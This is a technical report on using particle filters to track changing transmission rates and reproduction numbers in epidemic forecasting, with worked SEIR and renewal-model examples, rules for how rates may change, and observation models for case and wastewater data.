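# Particle filters for updating changing transmission rates in epidemic forecasts

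## What is being estimated, and from what data

A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, is a method for estimating the changing state of a system from noisy measurements that arrive over time. In epidemic forecasting, the system is an outbreak and the measurements are usually the daily case counts reported by a health agency. The forecaster runs thousands of simulations of the epidemic, called particles, each with its own infection numbers and its own value for how readily the disease is spreading. When a new count arrives, the forecaster drops the particles that fit it badly and copies those that fit it well. The resulting set gives an estimate of the current state of the epidemic, and running it forward without further data gives a forecast.

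Nobody can observe the speed of transmission directly, and case counts include only some infections, days after they happen. Forecasters therefore have to estimate current transmission using a model that relates it to case counts. They mostly use SEIR models or renewal models.

### The SEIR model and the transmission rate

The SEIR model divides a population of N people into four compartments: susceptible (S), exposed (E, infected but not yet able to infect others), infectious (I) and recovered (R, which usually includes the dead). The transmission rate, β_t, is the rate at which an infectious person infects others on day t when everyone is susceptible. It is the product of the number of contacts a day and the chance that a contact passes on the infection. Once part of the population is immune, only a share S_t/N of those contacts can lead to anything, so the expected number of new infections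 on day t is

β_t × (S_t / N) × I_t

*A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2024) simulates an epidemic of this kind in a population of 6,000, with a transmission rate of 0.45 a day, a mean stay of three days in the exposed compartment and a mean infectious period of five days. If 4,800 people are susceptible, 120 exposed, 100 infectious and 980 recovered on a given day, the expected number of new infections is 0.45 × (4,800/6,000) × 100 = 36. With a mean stay of three days, each exposed person has a daily chance of 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, of becoming infectious, so about 34 of them do. By the same reasoning, about 18 of the infectious recover. The next day starts with 4,764 susceptible, 122 exposed, 116 infectious and 998 recovered. These figures are averages; in the stochastic version, each of the three flows is a random draw from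 a binomial distribution, so two particles that start the day in the same state will usually end it in slightly different states.

If people halve their contacts overnight, β_t drops to 0.225 and new infections fall at once from 36 to 18. But 34 people who caught the disease earlier still become infectious that day, and the count of people who fall ill or test positive will hardly change for several days. In a simulated epidemic from the same review, the transmission rate rises and falls in a regular wave. The particle filter followed the wave with a short delay, which Temfack and Wyse attribute to this lag in the case data.

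### The reproduction number and the renewal equation

The reproduction number, R_t, is the average number of people whom one case infects under the conditions of day t. Above one the epidemic grows, and below one it shrinks. In the SEIR model it follows directly from the transmission rate:

R_t = β_t × (S_t / N) × mean infectious period

In the example R_t is 0.45 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.8, and halving contacts brings it to 0.9. R_t can also change while β_t stays the same. If β_t stays at 0.45 while the susceptible share falls from 80% to 50%, R_t falls from 1.8 to about 1.1 with no change in anyone's behaviour. In an outbreak that reaches only a tiny part of the population the distinction hardly matters, and *Multi-population stochastic modeling of Ebola in Sierra Leone* treats R_t as β_t times the mean infectious period. In a large epidemic it matters a good deal to a forecaster, because the SEIR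 equations project the loss of susceptible people but not the future of β_t, which depends on behaviour, policy and new variants that the equations don't model.

The renewal model has no compartments and calculates the expected number of infections today as R_t times a weighted sum of recent infections. Each weight is the probability that a transmission happens a given number of days after the infector's own infection. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 over three days. With 80 infections yesterday, 60 the day before and 40 the day before that, the weighted sum is 20 + 30 + 10 = 60. If R_t is 1.5, the model gives 90 expected infections today.

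Reversing the calculation gives an estimate of R_t from observed infections, so 90 infections divided by 60 gives an R_t of 1.5. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) recommends this estimator for near real-time use. A single day's count gives an imprecise estimate even with perfect reporting, so an estimate also has to use data from neighbouring days. For example, a count that follows the Poisson distribution (the standard model for random events that occur independently) with a mean of 90 will usually fall between about 72 and 109. That range corresponds to values of R_t from 1.2 to 1.8, which is the difference between slow and rapid growth.

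The primer's example also shows how R_t differs from the case reproduction number, which follows a group of infected people forward in time. In the example, R_t is 2 for two days and then drops to 1. A person infected just before those three days produces on average 0.5, 1 and 0.25 further cases on successive days, so the case reproduction number is 1.75. In this report, R_t means the instantaneous reproduction number, which describes the epidemic at a point in time, as Fraser (2007) put it in *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic*. The case reproduction number is awkward for judging an intervention because it begins to fall before the intervention starts, since people infected shortly beforehand have some of their later contacts cut off.

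Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers*, prove that the R_t of the SEIR model and the R_t of the renewal model are the same if everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else. A person who caught the disease k days ago infects, on average, β_t × (S_t / N) people today, multiplied by the probability of being infectious k days after infection. Those probabilities, added up over every k, equal the mean infectious period, since each infectious day counts once. The expected infections therefore add up to β_t × (S_t / N) times the mean infectious period, which is the SEIR formula for R_t.

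The proof also gives the renewal weights, which are the same probabilities divided by the mean infectious period. A forecaster who chooses the weights has therefore in effect chosen a latent period and an infectious period, even though renewal models have a reputation for needing few assumptions. The equal-mixing condition is restrictive. When Temfack and Wyse (2026) split the Irish population into four age groups in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, they had to compute R_t as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of who infects whom.

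### Why a constant rate drifts away from the data

With a fixed β in the SEIR model, R_t can only fall as susceptible people run out, so cases rise, peak and decline once. No single value of β can reproduce the COVID-19 epidemic in Ireland, which had two smaller peaks in April and November 2020 and a much larger one in January 2021. *Semi-Markov Models with Particle-Based Bayesian Inference for Epidemics* (Aschermayr, Kalogeropoulos and Demiris, 2026) concludes that SEIR models with constant transmission rates are poorly suited to both inference and prediction for COVID-19, because the rate changed with behaviour and policy.

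The error from assuming a constant transmission rate compounds quickly. Gostic and colleagues built a test epidemic in which the reproduction number for a fully susceptible population starts at 2.0, drops to 0.8 when interventions begin and returns to 1.15 when they partly lift. A forecaster who fits a constant rate to the opening phase carries 2.0 forward. Ignoring the loss of susceptible people, the projected number of new infections is 2.5 times too high one generation after the first change, about six times too high after two generations and more than fifteen times too high after three. Refitting the constant to the whole series is only a limited fix, because it gives a compromise value that is wrong in every phase. Ong, Chen and colleagues (2010) held the parameters constant in their own model in *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness*.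 They warned that estimates may shift over time as the fit compensates for effects missing from the model, and that an early forecast cannot account for later shifts.

A constant transmission rate can still be a correct assumption. In the simulated epidemic with a steady rate of 0.45, Temfack and Wyse recovered the true value within their 50% interval, though for roughly the first 25 days the data held too little information to narrow the range. But a forecaster in the middle of an outbreak cannot be sure that the rate will stay constant.

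### Hidden states and reported counts

Statisticians use a hidden-state model to handle a changing, unobserved quantity. The hidden state is everything about the epidemic that nobody observes directly. In an SEIR version, it consists of the four compartments and the current β_t. The model needs two probability distributions. The first describes how the epidemic changes, giving the probability of today's hidden state given the earlier ones. It combines the binomial flows of the worked example with a rule for how much β_t may change from one day to the next. The second, the observation model, gives the probability of the reported count given the hidden state.

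Suppose the surveillance system picks up 40% of new infectious cases. A particle with 34 such cases today implies about 14 reports, and a particle with 60 implies 24. If the agency reports 23, the second particle fits much better. Realistic observation models include more detail. For example, Temfack and Wyse's age-group model spreads each day's infections over the following days according to the delay between infection and report, adjusts for the day of the week, and allows more scatter in the counts than a Poisson distribution would.

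A fall in reported cases could mean less transmission, less testing or both, and the counts alone may not distinguish these, even when the observation model fits well. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) fixes the reporting fraction from expert knowledge. This is sensible but doesn't remove the uncertainty, because if testing declines unnoticed, the filter will estimate a drop in β_t that didn't happen.

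A second source of data can help. Aschermayr and colleagues fitted British deaths together with reported cases and obtained more precise and stable estimates than from deaths alone. Because deaths lag infections, the model has to keep 28 days of past infections in its hidden state. Safarishahrbijari and Osgood (2019), in *Social Media Surveillance for Outbreak Projection via Transmission Models*, combined laboratory-confirmed influenza cases in Manitoba and Quebec with daily counts of Google searches. They matched the search counts to the number of people in the model who were afraid of the disease.

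In the simplest hidden-state model based on the renewal equation, R_t is the only hidden quantity. The equation serves as the observation model, with past reported cases standing in for past infections. In the more realistic version that Steyn and colleagues describe, true infections are also hidden. The renewal equation then governs how infections change over time, and a separate observation model describes reporting. Because today's infections depend on those of several previous days, each particle must store its recent infection history. An SEIR particle doesn't need this history because its compartments already summarise the past.

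### Filtering, smoothing and forecasting

The same model can be used for filtering, smoothing and forecasting, which differ in the data they can use. Filtering estimates the state on a given day from data up to that day, such as R_t on 10 March from the counts up to 10 March. Smoothing also uses later data, such as the counts up to 24 March, to estimate R_t on 10 March. Forecasting predicts what happens after the last count, and how far ahead it predicts is called the horizon.

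Smoothed estimates are generally tighter because they draw on more evidence, which matters when comparing a published curve of R_t with what was available at the time. Later data can still leave the timing of a peak uncertain. Steyn and colleagues estimated when R_t peaked in New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave, using data up to 5 April 2020. Their best estimate was 17 March, with a peak of 6.8 (95% interval 4.9 to 10.3), but a second, lower peak on 22 March remained plausible even with two weeks of later data. Every forecast starts from the most recent day, for which only the filtered estimate exists.

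The same particle filter can produce forecasts. Steyn and colleagues treat future counts as missing data, so the particles keep moving under the rules of the epidemic model but are no longer compared with counts.

### From target tracking to daily surveillance

Particle filters came out of engineering. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, introduced the bootstrap filter to track a moving target from noisy bearings, using random samples to represent the probability distribution of its position. The standard tool at the time, the extended Kalman filter, replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations and assumes a bell-shaped distribution. In one strongly nonlinear test, its 95% region contained the true state only about 30% of the time, while the bootstrap filter with 500 samples stayed close to the truth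 on most steps. Others had similar ideas around the same time. Johansen (2024), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, points to a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea, and to technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. By 2009, Ong and colleagues were using the method for daily epidemic surveillance, with influenza reports from clinics in Singapore. Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014), in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza*, compared three particle filters with three other filters on the same disease.

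What suits the method to surveillance is that it works from yesterday's answer. In symbols, with x_t for the hidden state and y_t for the count on day t,

P(x_t | counts to day t) ∝ P(y_t | x_t) × P(x_t | counts to day t − 1)

The last factor comes from moving yesterday's particles forward by one day, and the factor before it comes from the observation model. For an SEIR model with known fixed parameters, the older counts are not needed again, because the particles already reflect them. The main alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), runs a long random search through possible histories of the whole epidemic. As Temfack and Wyse note, it must generally be refitted whenever new data arrive, and the fit takes more computation as the series lengthens.

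Refitting a single national series every day is manageable, so updating is mainly useful with many regions or age groups, or with elaborate models. Steyn and colleagues estimated the smoothness of R_t for a 100-day New Zealand series by running a particle filter through the entire series 200 times, which took about ten seconds on a laptop. Refitting also handles corrections to the data more simply. If an agency revises last week's counts, the particles selected using the old counts are no longer the right ones, and the forecaster has to return to a set saved from before that week and run the filter forward again. Unknown fixed parameters, such as the mean infectious period, further complicate updating. Temfack and Wyse observe that some epidemic schemes described as sequential still return to the full history whenever they refresh their parameter values.

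## Letting the transmission rate change from day to day

When the transmission rate is part of the hidden state, each particle has its own β_t and compartments. Each day, before the new count arrives, the program changes each particle's β_t by a random amount and then runs the epidemic model forward with the new value.

The filter compares β_t with data only indirectly, through the reports each particle implies. In the earlier SEIR example, a particle with a β_t of 0.45 produced 36 new infections on average. A second particle with the same compartments but a β_t of 0.60 would produce 48. For some days the reports they imply hardly differ, because the newly infected are still in the exposed compartment. After that, the second particle implies more reports. If the counts are high, the filter copies the second particle more often, along with its higher β_t.

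Any number of parameters can vary over time in this way. *Applying particle filtering in both aggregated and age-structured population compartmental models*, a study of measles before vaccination, lets both the transmission rate and the probability that a case is reported vary.

The rule for the daily change matters most where data are scarce. In *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to estimate a time varying reproduction number*, Storvik, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2023) ran three rules on the same Norwegian data on hospital admissions and COVID-19 tests, with 20,000 particles each. The rules gave similar estimates of R_t up to July 2021. Their three-week forecasts also had similar averages, but the uncertainty grew at different rates because, after the last count, only the rule determines how R_t can change.

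### Random walks on R_t and on its logarithm

The simplest rule is a Gaussian random walk, in which today's value is yesterday's plus a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

R_t = R_{t−1} + σ × ε_t, with ε_t a standard normal draw

Plank, Watson and Maclaren (2024), in *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand*, used this rule with σ = 0.025 a day. The daily steps are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total change after n days is σ√n. That is about 0.066 after a week and 0.115 after three weeks. If R_t is 1.2 today, it has a 95% chance under this rule of being between about 0.98 and 1.42 in three weeks. The range is centred on 1.2 because the walk is equally likely to go up or down.

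This walk has two awkward properties. It can in principle take R_t below zero, which is meaningless, and its steps are the same size whether R_t is 3 or 0.5. A random walk on the logarithm avoids both:

log β_t = log β_{t−1} + σ × ε_t

Each step now multiplies β_t by a random factor, so the rate stays positive and σ is roughly a proportional change, with a σ of 0.1 meaning a typical daily change of about 10%. In *Capturing the time-varying drivers of an epidemic using stochastic dynamical systems*, Dureau, Kalogeropoulos and Baguelin (2012) recommend the continuous-time version, Brownian motion, when little is known in advance about the shape of the curve. In *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models*, Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018) see the same advantage, that nobody has to specify a mathematical function for how the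 rate changes.

The drawback of a random walk is that its range of possible values keeps widening. Storvik and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.176 for a random walk on the log of Norway's R_t. Starting from an R_t of 1, this walk has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 4.9 after three weeks. Its median stays at 1, but its mean climbs to about 1.4 because a step up on the log scale changes R_t more than an equal step down. A forecaster who reports the mean would therefore project a rise in transmission that the data don't support.

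The transmission rate can also change less often than daily. *An approximate diffusion process for environmental stochasticity in infectious disease transmission modelling* (2022) explains that users of MCMC often space the steps out because each extra step in each region adds an unknown for the sampler to estimate. A particle filter draws only the newest step each day, so daily steps add little computation.

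If the transmission rate changes gradually, a forecaster can model the trend in β_t as a random walk, instead of β_t itself, which gives smoother paths. Dureau and colleagues tried this on the 2009 influenza pandemic in England, but the plain random walk scored better on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity.

### Bounds, long-run averages and sudden switches

Some quantities have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A logit walk keeps a parameter between two bounds, a and b, by letting an unbounded quantity x take the random walk and converting it:

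β_t = a + (b − a) × e^(x_t) / (1 + e^(x_t))

*A Bayesian approach to estimate changes in condom use* (2012) applies the formula with bounds of 0 and 1 to the share of people using condoms. Safarishahrbijari and Osgood applied a logit walk to fractions in their influenza model. The same change in x moves β_t less near the bounds. With bounds of 0 and 0.9, a change of 0.1 in x moves β_t by about 0.022 when β_t is 0.45, but by only 0.004 when it is 0.855. Over a long period without data, x keeps spreading in both directions, so the particles collect near the two bounds. Fixed bounds suit a proportion, but the upper bound on a transmission rate is a guess, and if a new variant pushes the real rate above it, no particle can reach that rate.

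A mean-reverting process keeps the rate in a plausible range without a hard limit. In the Black-Karasinski process, which comes from finance, the logarithm of β_t is always drawn back towards a long-run average μ. If s is the long-run standard deviation of log β_t and λ the speed of return, the value n days ahead is

log β_{t+n} = μ + (log β_t − μ) × e^(−λn) + s × √(1 − e^(−2λn)) × ε

Suppose that 1/λ is 35 days and s is 0.4. A gap between log β_t and its average then halves in about 24 days. The standard deviation of log β_t is 0.09 one day ahead and 0.33 three weeks ahead, and it never exceeds 0.4. For a random walk in log β_t with the same daily step, the standard deviation is 0.43 after three weeks and 1.8 after a year.

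Drennan, Covington and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating dynamic transmission rates with a Black-Karasinski process in stochastic SIHR models*, tested the process in a model with a compartment for hospital patients. From 250 days of simulated admissions, they recovered μ and s well but not λ. They then simulated epidemics with values of 1/λ between 1 and 98 days and ran the filter on each with right and wrong settings. A wrong λ often did little harm to the estimated path of β_t. Setting 1/λ to 35 days ranked best overall, so they used that value for influenza admissions in Arizona over two winters. That value is a compromise across the simulated range and was not estimated from influenza data. Their test also doesn't show that a wrong λ is harmless in a forecast, where no new counts arrive to correct the pull towards the average.

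That pull assumes that real transmission rates tend to return to a particular level. Storvik and colleagues fitted a discrete version in which log R_t returns towards zero, meaning an R_t of 1. They estimated that 56% of any gap remains after one day and only 6% after five. They justify the pull by arguing that the Norwegian government tightened rules quickly when R_t rose well above 1 and relaxed them when the epidemic was under control. Of their three rules, this one predicted the data best, by a margin larger than the random error of the method. But they scored predictions one day ahead, and there would be much less reason to assume a pull towards 1 in a country that let a wave run its course.

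A rule made of small steps poorly describes the effect of a lockdown that cuts contacts overnight. The third Norwegian rule keeps R_t constant on most days and lets it jump on the others. The estimated chance of a jump was about 16% a day, or roughly one jump every six days, and a typical jump multiplied or divided R_t by 1.8. Such a path can still approximate gradual change. *Detecting Changes in the Transmission Rate of a Stochastic Epidemic Model* (2022) fits a step function by MCMC and reports a close approximation even when the true rate in a simulation varied smoothly.

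Feng and Wang (2023), in *A switching state-space transmission model for tracking epidemics and assessing interventions*, restrict the jumps to a few levels, or regimes. In their two-regime example, the transmission rate is β in the first regime and 0.5β in the second. The model also needs the probability of moving from each regime to every other. If the chance of staying in a regime is 95% a day, the regime lasts 20 days on average. Each particle carries a label for its current regime, and these labels can be used to estimate, for example, when restrictions began to take effect. The design has two weaknesses. The multiplier on β cannot exceed 1, so no regime can represent a variant that spreads faster than the original virus did before any restrictions. Also, few particles enter a new regime when the switch is unlikely. With a 2% chance, only about 20 in 1,000 switch on a given day. To deal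 with this, Feng and Wang assign the same number of particles to every regime.

### What the step size does

In a random walk, σ determines how much an unexpected count changes the filter's estimate of the transmission rate. If σ is small, few particles have moved far enough to match the count, so the estimate lags behind real change. If σ is large, some particle will match almost any count, so the estimate follows noise.

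A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Take the renewal example again, with about 90 infections a day and a weighted sum of 60, and suppose that infections are visible on the day they happen. The raw daily value of R_t, infections divided by the weighted sum, has a standard deviation of √90 / 60, or about 0.16. For a random walk observed with normally distributed noise of constant size, the Kalman filter gives the exact answer, and the particle filter would come close to it:

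| σ per day | Share of the gap to the raw value closed each day | Days to cover half of a sudden change | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3% | 22 | 0.03 |
| 0.025 | 15% | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The last column is correct only if transmission changes at the pace implied by σ. If R_t drops suddenly by 0.6, a filter with σ = 0.005 still overestimates it by about 0.5 after five days, while its 95% interval extends only about 0.05 either side of the estimate. A filter with too small a σ therefore responds late and produces intervals that are too narrow. In real surveillance, the delay between infection and report adds to every figure in the third column.

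The same σ makes the filter respond faster in a larger outbreak. With 9,000 infections a day instead of 90, the raw value of R_t is ten times more precise, and a filter with σ = 0.025 closes 77% of the gap each day. The filter's speed depends on the size of σ relative to the noise, which also depends on how much scatter the observation model allows. This is one reason Steyn and colleagues warn that σ is not directly interpretable on its own. For New Zealand's first wave in 2020, when R_t rose and fell sharply within weeks, they estimated a σ of 0.24 on the log scale. Near an R_t of 1, that is almost ten times the step Plank and colleagues chose for the same country in 2022–23.

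When there are very few cases, the counts carry so little information that the estimate of β_t depends mostly on the model's rule for how β_t changes. Drennan and colleagues found that their estimates of β_t were inaccurate in such periods, and they analyzed only periods with more than five cases.

Forecasters can estimate σ from the data, but many set it by judgement. Plank and colleagues looked for a balance between responding to new trends and overfitting. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters for forecasting COVID-19 cases* describes choosing both the size and the frequency of the steps by trial and error.

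### What a changing parameter measures

In practice, the estimate of β_t absorbs everything affecting the counts that the rest of the model leaves out, including school holidays, masks, the weather, a new variant, and mistakes in the model itself. Dureau and colleagues deliberately let this happen. Their SEIR equations have no randomness in the flows between compartments, so β_t has to absorb any mismatch that the observation noise does not cover.

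Drennan and colleagues also use a model with no randomness in the flows between compartments. It allows no reinfection, so the susceptible compartment can run low towards the end of an influenza season. In their results, the model could then match the remaining admissions only with a very high β_t, which, taken literally, would mean that influenza becomes more contagious as the season ends. They suggest adding random variation to the flows, which would absorb part of the mismatch between the model and the data.

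Conflicting data can have a similar effect. In *Dynamics of the COVID-19 epidemic in Ireland under mitigation*, Cazelles, Nguyen-Van-Yen and colleagues (2021) fitted reported cases up to late March 2020 and hospital data from then on. Their R_t has a peak where the two series meet, which they attribute to the model compensating for diverging trends. They also report that R_t fell by 78% between 1 March and 1 May, and by 86% between 12 March, when schools closed, and 1 May. If both figures are right, R_t was more than 50% higher on 12 March than on 1 March. Some of that rise may be real and some may come from the artificial peak, and the size of the reduction depends on how much is real.

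They attribute the falls to the lockdowns because of the timing. That is plausible for a drop so steep, but the timing is evidence from outside the filter. People already staying at home out of fear would have produced the same decline in β_t. Adding a second changing parameter for voluntary avoidance may not separate the two, because such a term should be very difficult to estimate together with β_t, according to the *Correction* (2019) to the earlier paper by Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau. For example, if contacts halve while the chance of infection per contact doubles, every expected count stays the same.

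Outside information can sometimes help show why an epidemic is declining. By 1 August 2009, the first wave of pandemic influenza in England was receding and schools had closed. Either the holidays had reduced contacts, in which case a second wave could follow in September, or enough people had become immune to stop the epidemic for good. To distinguish between these explanations, Dureau and colleagues looked at whether the transmission rate, β_t, had fallen since 13 July, because it need not have fallen if immunity explained the decline.

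The answer depended on the number of infections per recorded case. With a factor of 10, the whole 95% interval for the change in β_t was below zero, which suggested a holiday effect. A larger factor means that more people were already immune, so β_t need not have fallen as much. The interval reached zero only at a factor of about 70, which the researchers judged unrealistic. A second wave did come in the autumn. The filter estimated the size of the fall in β_t, but the conclusion also depended on a judgement about under-reporting that could not be made from the case counts alone.

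### Tracking immunity or letting R_t absorb it

The English example was possible only because the model tracked susceptible people. A renewal model has no susceptible compartment, so growing immunity appears as a lower R_t. Dureau and colleagues prefer β_t because an R_t measured in one population gives little information about another with a different history of infection.

In a large wave, the loss of susceptible people can move R_t further than a random walk allows for. Suppose that R_t is 1.2, 80% of the population is susceptible, and 1% of the population catches the disease every day for three weeks. The susceptible share drops to 59%, and with β_t unchanged, an SEIR model projects that R_t will fall to about 0.89. A random walk on R_t with σ = 0.025 stays centred on 1.2, and a fall of that size is nearly three standard deviations from the centre. If only 0.05% of the population catches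 the disease each day, R_t falls by little more than 1%, so ignoring the loss of susceptible people makes almost no difference to the renewal model.

The accuracy of the SEIR projection depends on its estimate of the susceptible share. If reported cases so far total 5% of the population, 90% of people are still susceptible if the system detects half of all infections, but only 50% are if it detects one in ten. With a mean infectious period of five days, an R_t of 1.2 then implies a β_t of 0.27 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. R_t is the same in both cases because a constant reporting fraction cancels out of the renewal equation.

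Plank and colleagues chose the renewal model because an SEIR version would have needed assumptions about the share of infections detected, the protection from vaccines and past infection, and how fast that protection wanes. By 2022–23, most reported cases in New Zealand came from self-reported home tests, and the population had immunity from several sources, so none of these quantities was easy to estimate. They accept that their random walk does not account for the loss of susceptible people, does not explain why transmission changes, and is unsuitable for forecasts more than a few weeks ahead.

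The renewal model makes sense for short forecasts when immunity is complicated and changes slowly. In a new epidemic that is infecting a large share of the population within weeks, the SEIR model is the better choice, even if under-reporting can only be estimated roughly, because the renewal model leaves out the main reason cases will fall, which is that fewer people remain susceptible. The forecaster can run the SEIR model with several reporting fractions to see how much the projected peak depends on that value.

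## Comparing the model with a day's case count

SEIR and renewal models simulate infections, while the health agency publishes counts of reported cases. The observation model converts a particle's infections into an expected number of case reports for the day. It then calculates the probability of the published count given that expected number, and this probability determines the particle's weight.

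### From infections to expected reports

The expected number of reports on day t is

μ_t = ρ_t × c_t × (d_1 × I_{t−1} + d_2 × I_{t−2} + …)

Here I is the number of new infections on each earlier day, and d_u is the probability that a report arrives u days after infection. ρ_t is the share of infections that the system ever reports, and c_t is a factor for the day of the week.

Suppose that 20% of reports arrive one day after infection, 50% after two days and 30% after three. With 100 infections yesterday, 80 the day before and 60 the day before that, the weighted sum is 20 + 40 + 18 = 78. If the system detects 40% of infections, the particle predicts about 31 reports on an average day and about 22 on a Sunday, when reporting runs at 70% of its usual level.

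Real delays are longer. *Jointly estimating epidemiological dynamics of Covid-19 from case and wastewater data* (Watson, Plank and colleagues, 2024) used a mean of 5.8 days from infection to report for New Zealand in 2022, with a standard deviation of 2.6 days. The weighted sum therefore turns a sudden change in infections into a gradual change in reports. Delays can also change over time as testing habits do, so Plank and colleagues recalculated the time from symptoms to report for every forecast, using cases from the previous 70 days.

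Studies have handled the weekly pattern in several ways. Plank and colleagues compared each weekday's count with the seven-day average over 15 weeks and put the resulting factors into the observation model. Watson and colleagues removed the pattern from the counts before running the filter, which is simpler but changes the noise. If reporting halves on Sundays, a Sunday count of 50 is corrected to 100. Under a Poisson distribution, the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 14, while a real count of 100 would have a standard deviation of 10. Steyn and colleagues tried two other approaches. In one, they estimated the factors together with the other fixed parameters. In the other, they added up each week's cases, so the filter compared particles with data only once a week.

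### Noise and dispersion

Even a particle with exactly the right infections will rarely predict the exact count. The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Real counts usually scatter more than that because of clusters, backlogs and differences between clinics, so most forecasters use the negative binomial distribution. With an expected count μ and dispersion k, the probability of a count y is

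P(y) = Γ(y + k) / (Γ(k) × y!) × (k / (k + μ))^k × (μ / (k + μ))^y

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The mean is μ and the variance is μ + μ²/k.

The choice of k determines how strongly the filter responds to a surprising count. Suppose that the particles' predictions for today average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the agency reports 130:

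| Noise model | Standard deviation of a count when 100 is expected | Weight of a particle predicting 130, relative to one predicting 100 | Average prediction after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 10 | 61 | 120 |
| Negative binomial, k = 100 | 14 | 7 | 115 |
| Negative binomial, k = 5 | 46 | 1.2 | 103 |

With k = 5, the filter treats the extra 30 cases almost entirely as noise. A real rise in transmission would have to last many days before the estimate changed much.

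The formula is easy to get wrong. *Predictive accuracy of particle filtering in dynamic models supporting outbreak projections* (Safarishahrbijari, Teyhouee and colleagues, 2017), a study of pandemic influenza in Manitoba, gives it correctly in slightly different notation. *Real-Time Epidemiology and Acute Care Need Monitoring and Forecasting for COVID-19* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research group on the Canadian city of Saskatoon, swaps the two exponents. The swapped version has a mean of k²/μ, so with k = 5 a particle that predicts 100 cases would give the highest probability to a count of zero. This is probably a misprint, since a filter that used it would favour particles with few infections whenever cases were high. Checking that the mean is μ before using the formula in software would catch the error. Steyn and colleagues also write dispersion as φ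 = 1/k, so in their paper a larger value means more noise.

Dispersion matters more as counts grow. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(1/μ + 1/k). Under a Poisson distribution, this ratio shrinks to 1% at 10,000 cases a day, but it never falls below 10% with k = 100 or 45% with k = 5. This limits how much faster the filter can respond in a large outbreak than in a small one. Plank and colleagues set k at 100 and describe the resulting distribution as close to Poisson. That is true for a few dozen hospital admissions a day, but not for 1,000 cases, where the standard deviation is 105 instead of the Poisson value of 32.

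Forecasters can estimate k, but the estimate also reflects any variation the model doesn't explain. Watson and colleagues estimated k at 31 for the first three months of 2022, when the first Omicron wave rose and fell quickly, and at between 150 and 330 for later periods. When Steyn and colleagues ignored the weekly pattern in New Zealand data from 2024, their estimate of k fell from about 91 to about 14, because the model could only treat low weekend counts as noise. The estimates of R_t stayed similar, but the 95% intervals were too wide and contained every observed count. When the model included weekday factors, the intervals contained 96.9% of the counts.

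Safarishahrbijari and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 32 for daily influenza counts. Larger values gave smaller forecast errors on average, although k made little difference when the step size for the contact rate was small. The data came from a single epidemic, and the best value was the largest they tried, so the result doesn't identify an ideal k.

A practical reason for choosing the negative binomial distribution is that it gives every count some probability. Under a binomial distribution, which might seem the natural choice for a share of infections, a particle with 20 new cases cannot produce 23 reports, so its weight would be exactly zero. If that happened to every particle, the filter would have no particles left to copy.

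### When testing changes

An increase in testing can look like an increase in transmission because reported cases depend on both the number of infections and the share reported. Suppose infections hold steady at 1,000 a day while the reported share rises from 20% to 30% over a week. Reports then rise from 200 to 300 a day. If the average time between one infection and the next is 3.3 days, as Plank and colleagues assumed for Omicron, a filter that assumes a fixed reporting share will estimate an R_t of about 1.2 when the true value is 1.

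Once the share settles at 30%, the estimate of R_t returns to 1, but the estimate of infections stays 50% too high. The error in a renewal model's forecasts of reports is therefore mostly temporary. In an SEIR model the error lasts longer, because the excess estimated infections use up susceptible people in the model and bring the projected peak forward.

In Manitoba, Safarishahrbijari and colleagues let the reported share follow a random walk on the logit scale. This allows for uncertainty in that share but doesn't resolve it, because with case counts alone, a rise in reports will mostly change the estimate of whichever parameter has the larger step size.

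Data on the number of tests can help. Li and colleagues used a formula for infections found through contact tracing and screening:

infections found = U × (1 − e^(−αV/U))

U is the number of infected people not yet diagnosed, V is the number of tests, and α is the number of infections found per test when tests are scarce. If U is 1,000 and α is 0.1, then 10,000 tests find 632 infections and 20,000 find 865, so doubling the tests raises the count by only 37%. When tests are scarce, the count gives almost no information about the size of the epidemic. For example, 1,000 tests find about 95 infections if U is 1,000 and about 98 if U is 2,000. The approach also requires a record of how many tests people took, which New Zealand no longer had once most people tested themselves at home.

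The alternative is data that don't depend on testing. Hospital admissions are more consistent than case counts, but they come later, and the share of infected people who need a hospital changes with age, immunity and variant. Wastewater contains virus from people who never take a test. Watson and colleagues built a filter in which R_t, daily infections and the share of infections that are reported are hidden. The filter compares each particle with case reports and the amount of viral genetic material in New Zealand's sewage. The expected amount of genetic material is a weighted sum of past infections multiplied by the average amount an infected person sheds. The noise around it is larger on days when the samples cover fewer people.

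In July 2022, reported cases peaked at 49% of their peak in the first Omicron wave. The filter estimated that infections reached about 78% of their earlier peak and that much of the apparent difference came from reduced reporting. A health service relying on cases alone would have badly underestimated the second wave. The estimates of R_t changed much less. Without wastewater data, the filter produced a similar R_t curve with larger fluctuations, as one would expect if most changes in reporting were gradual.

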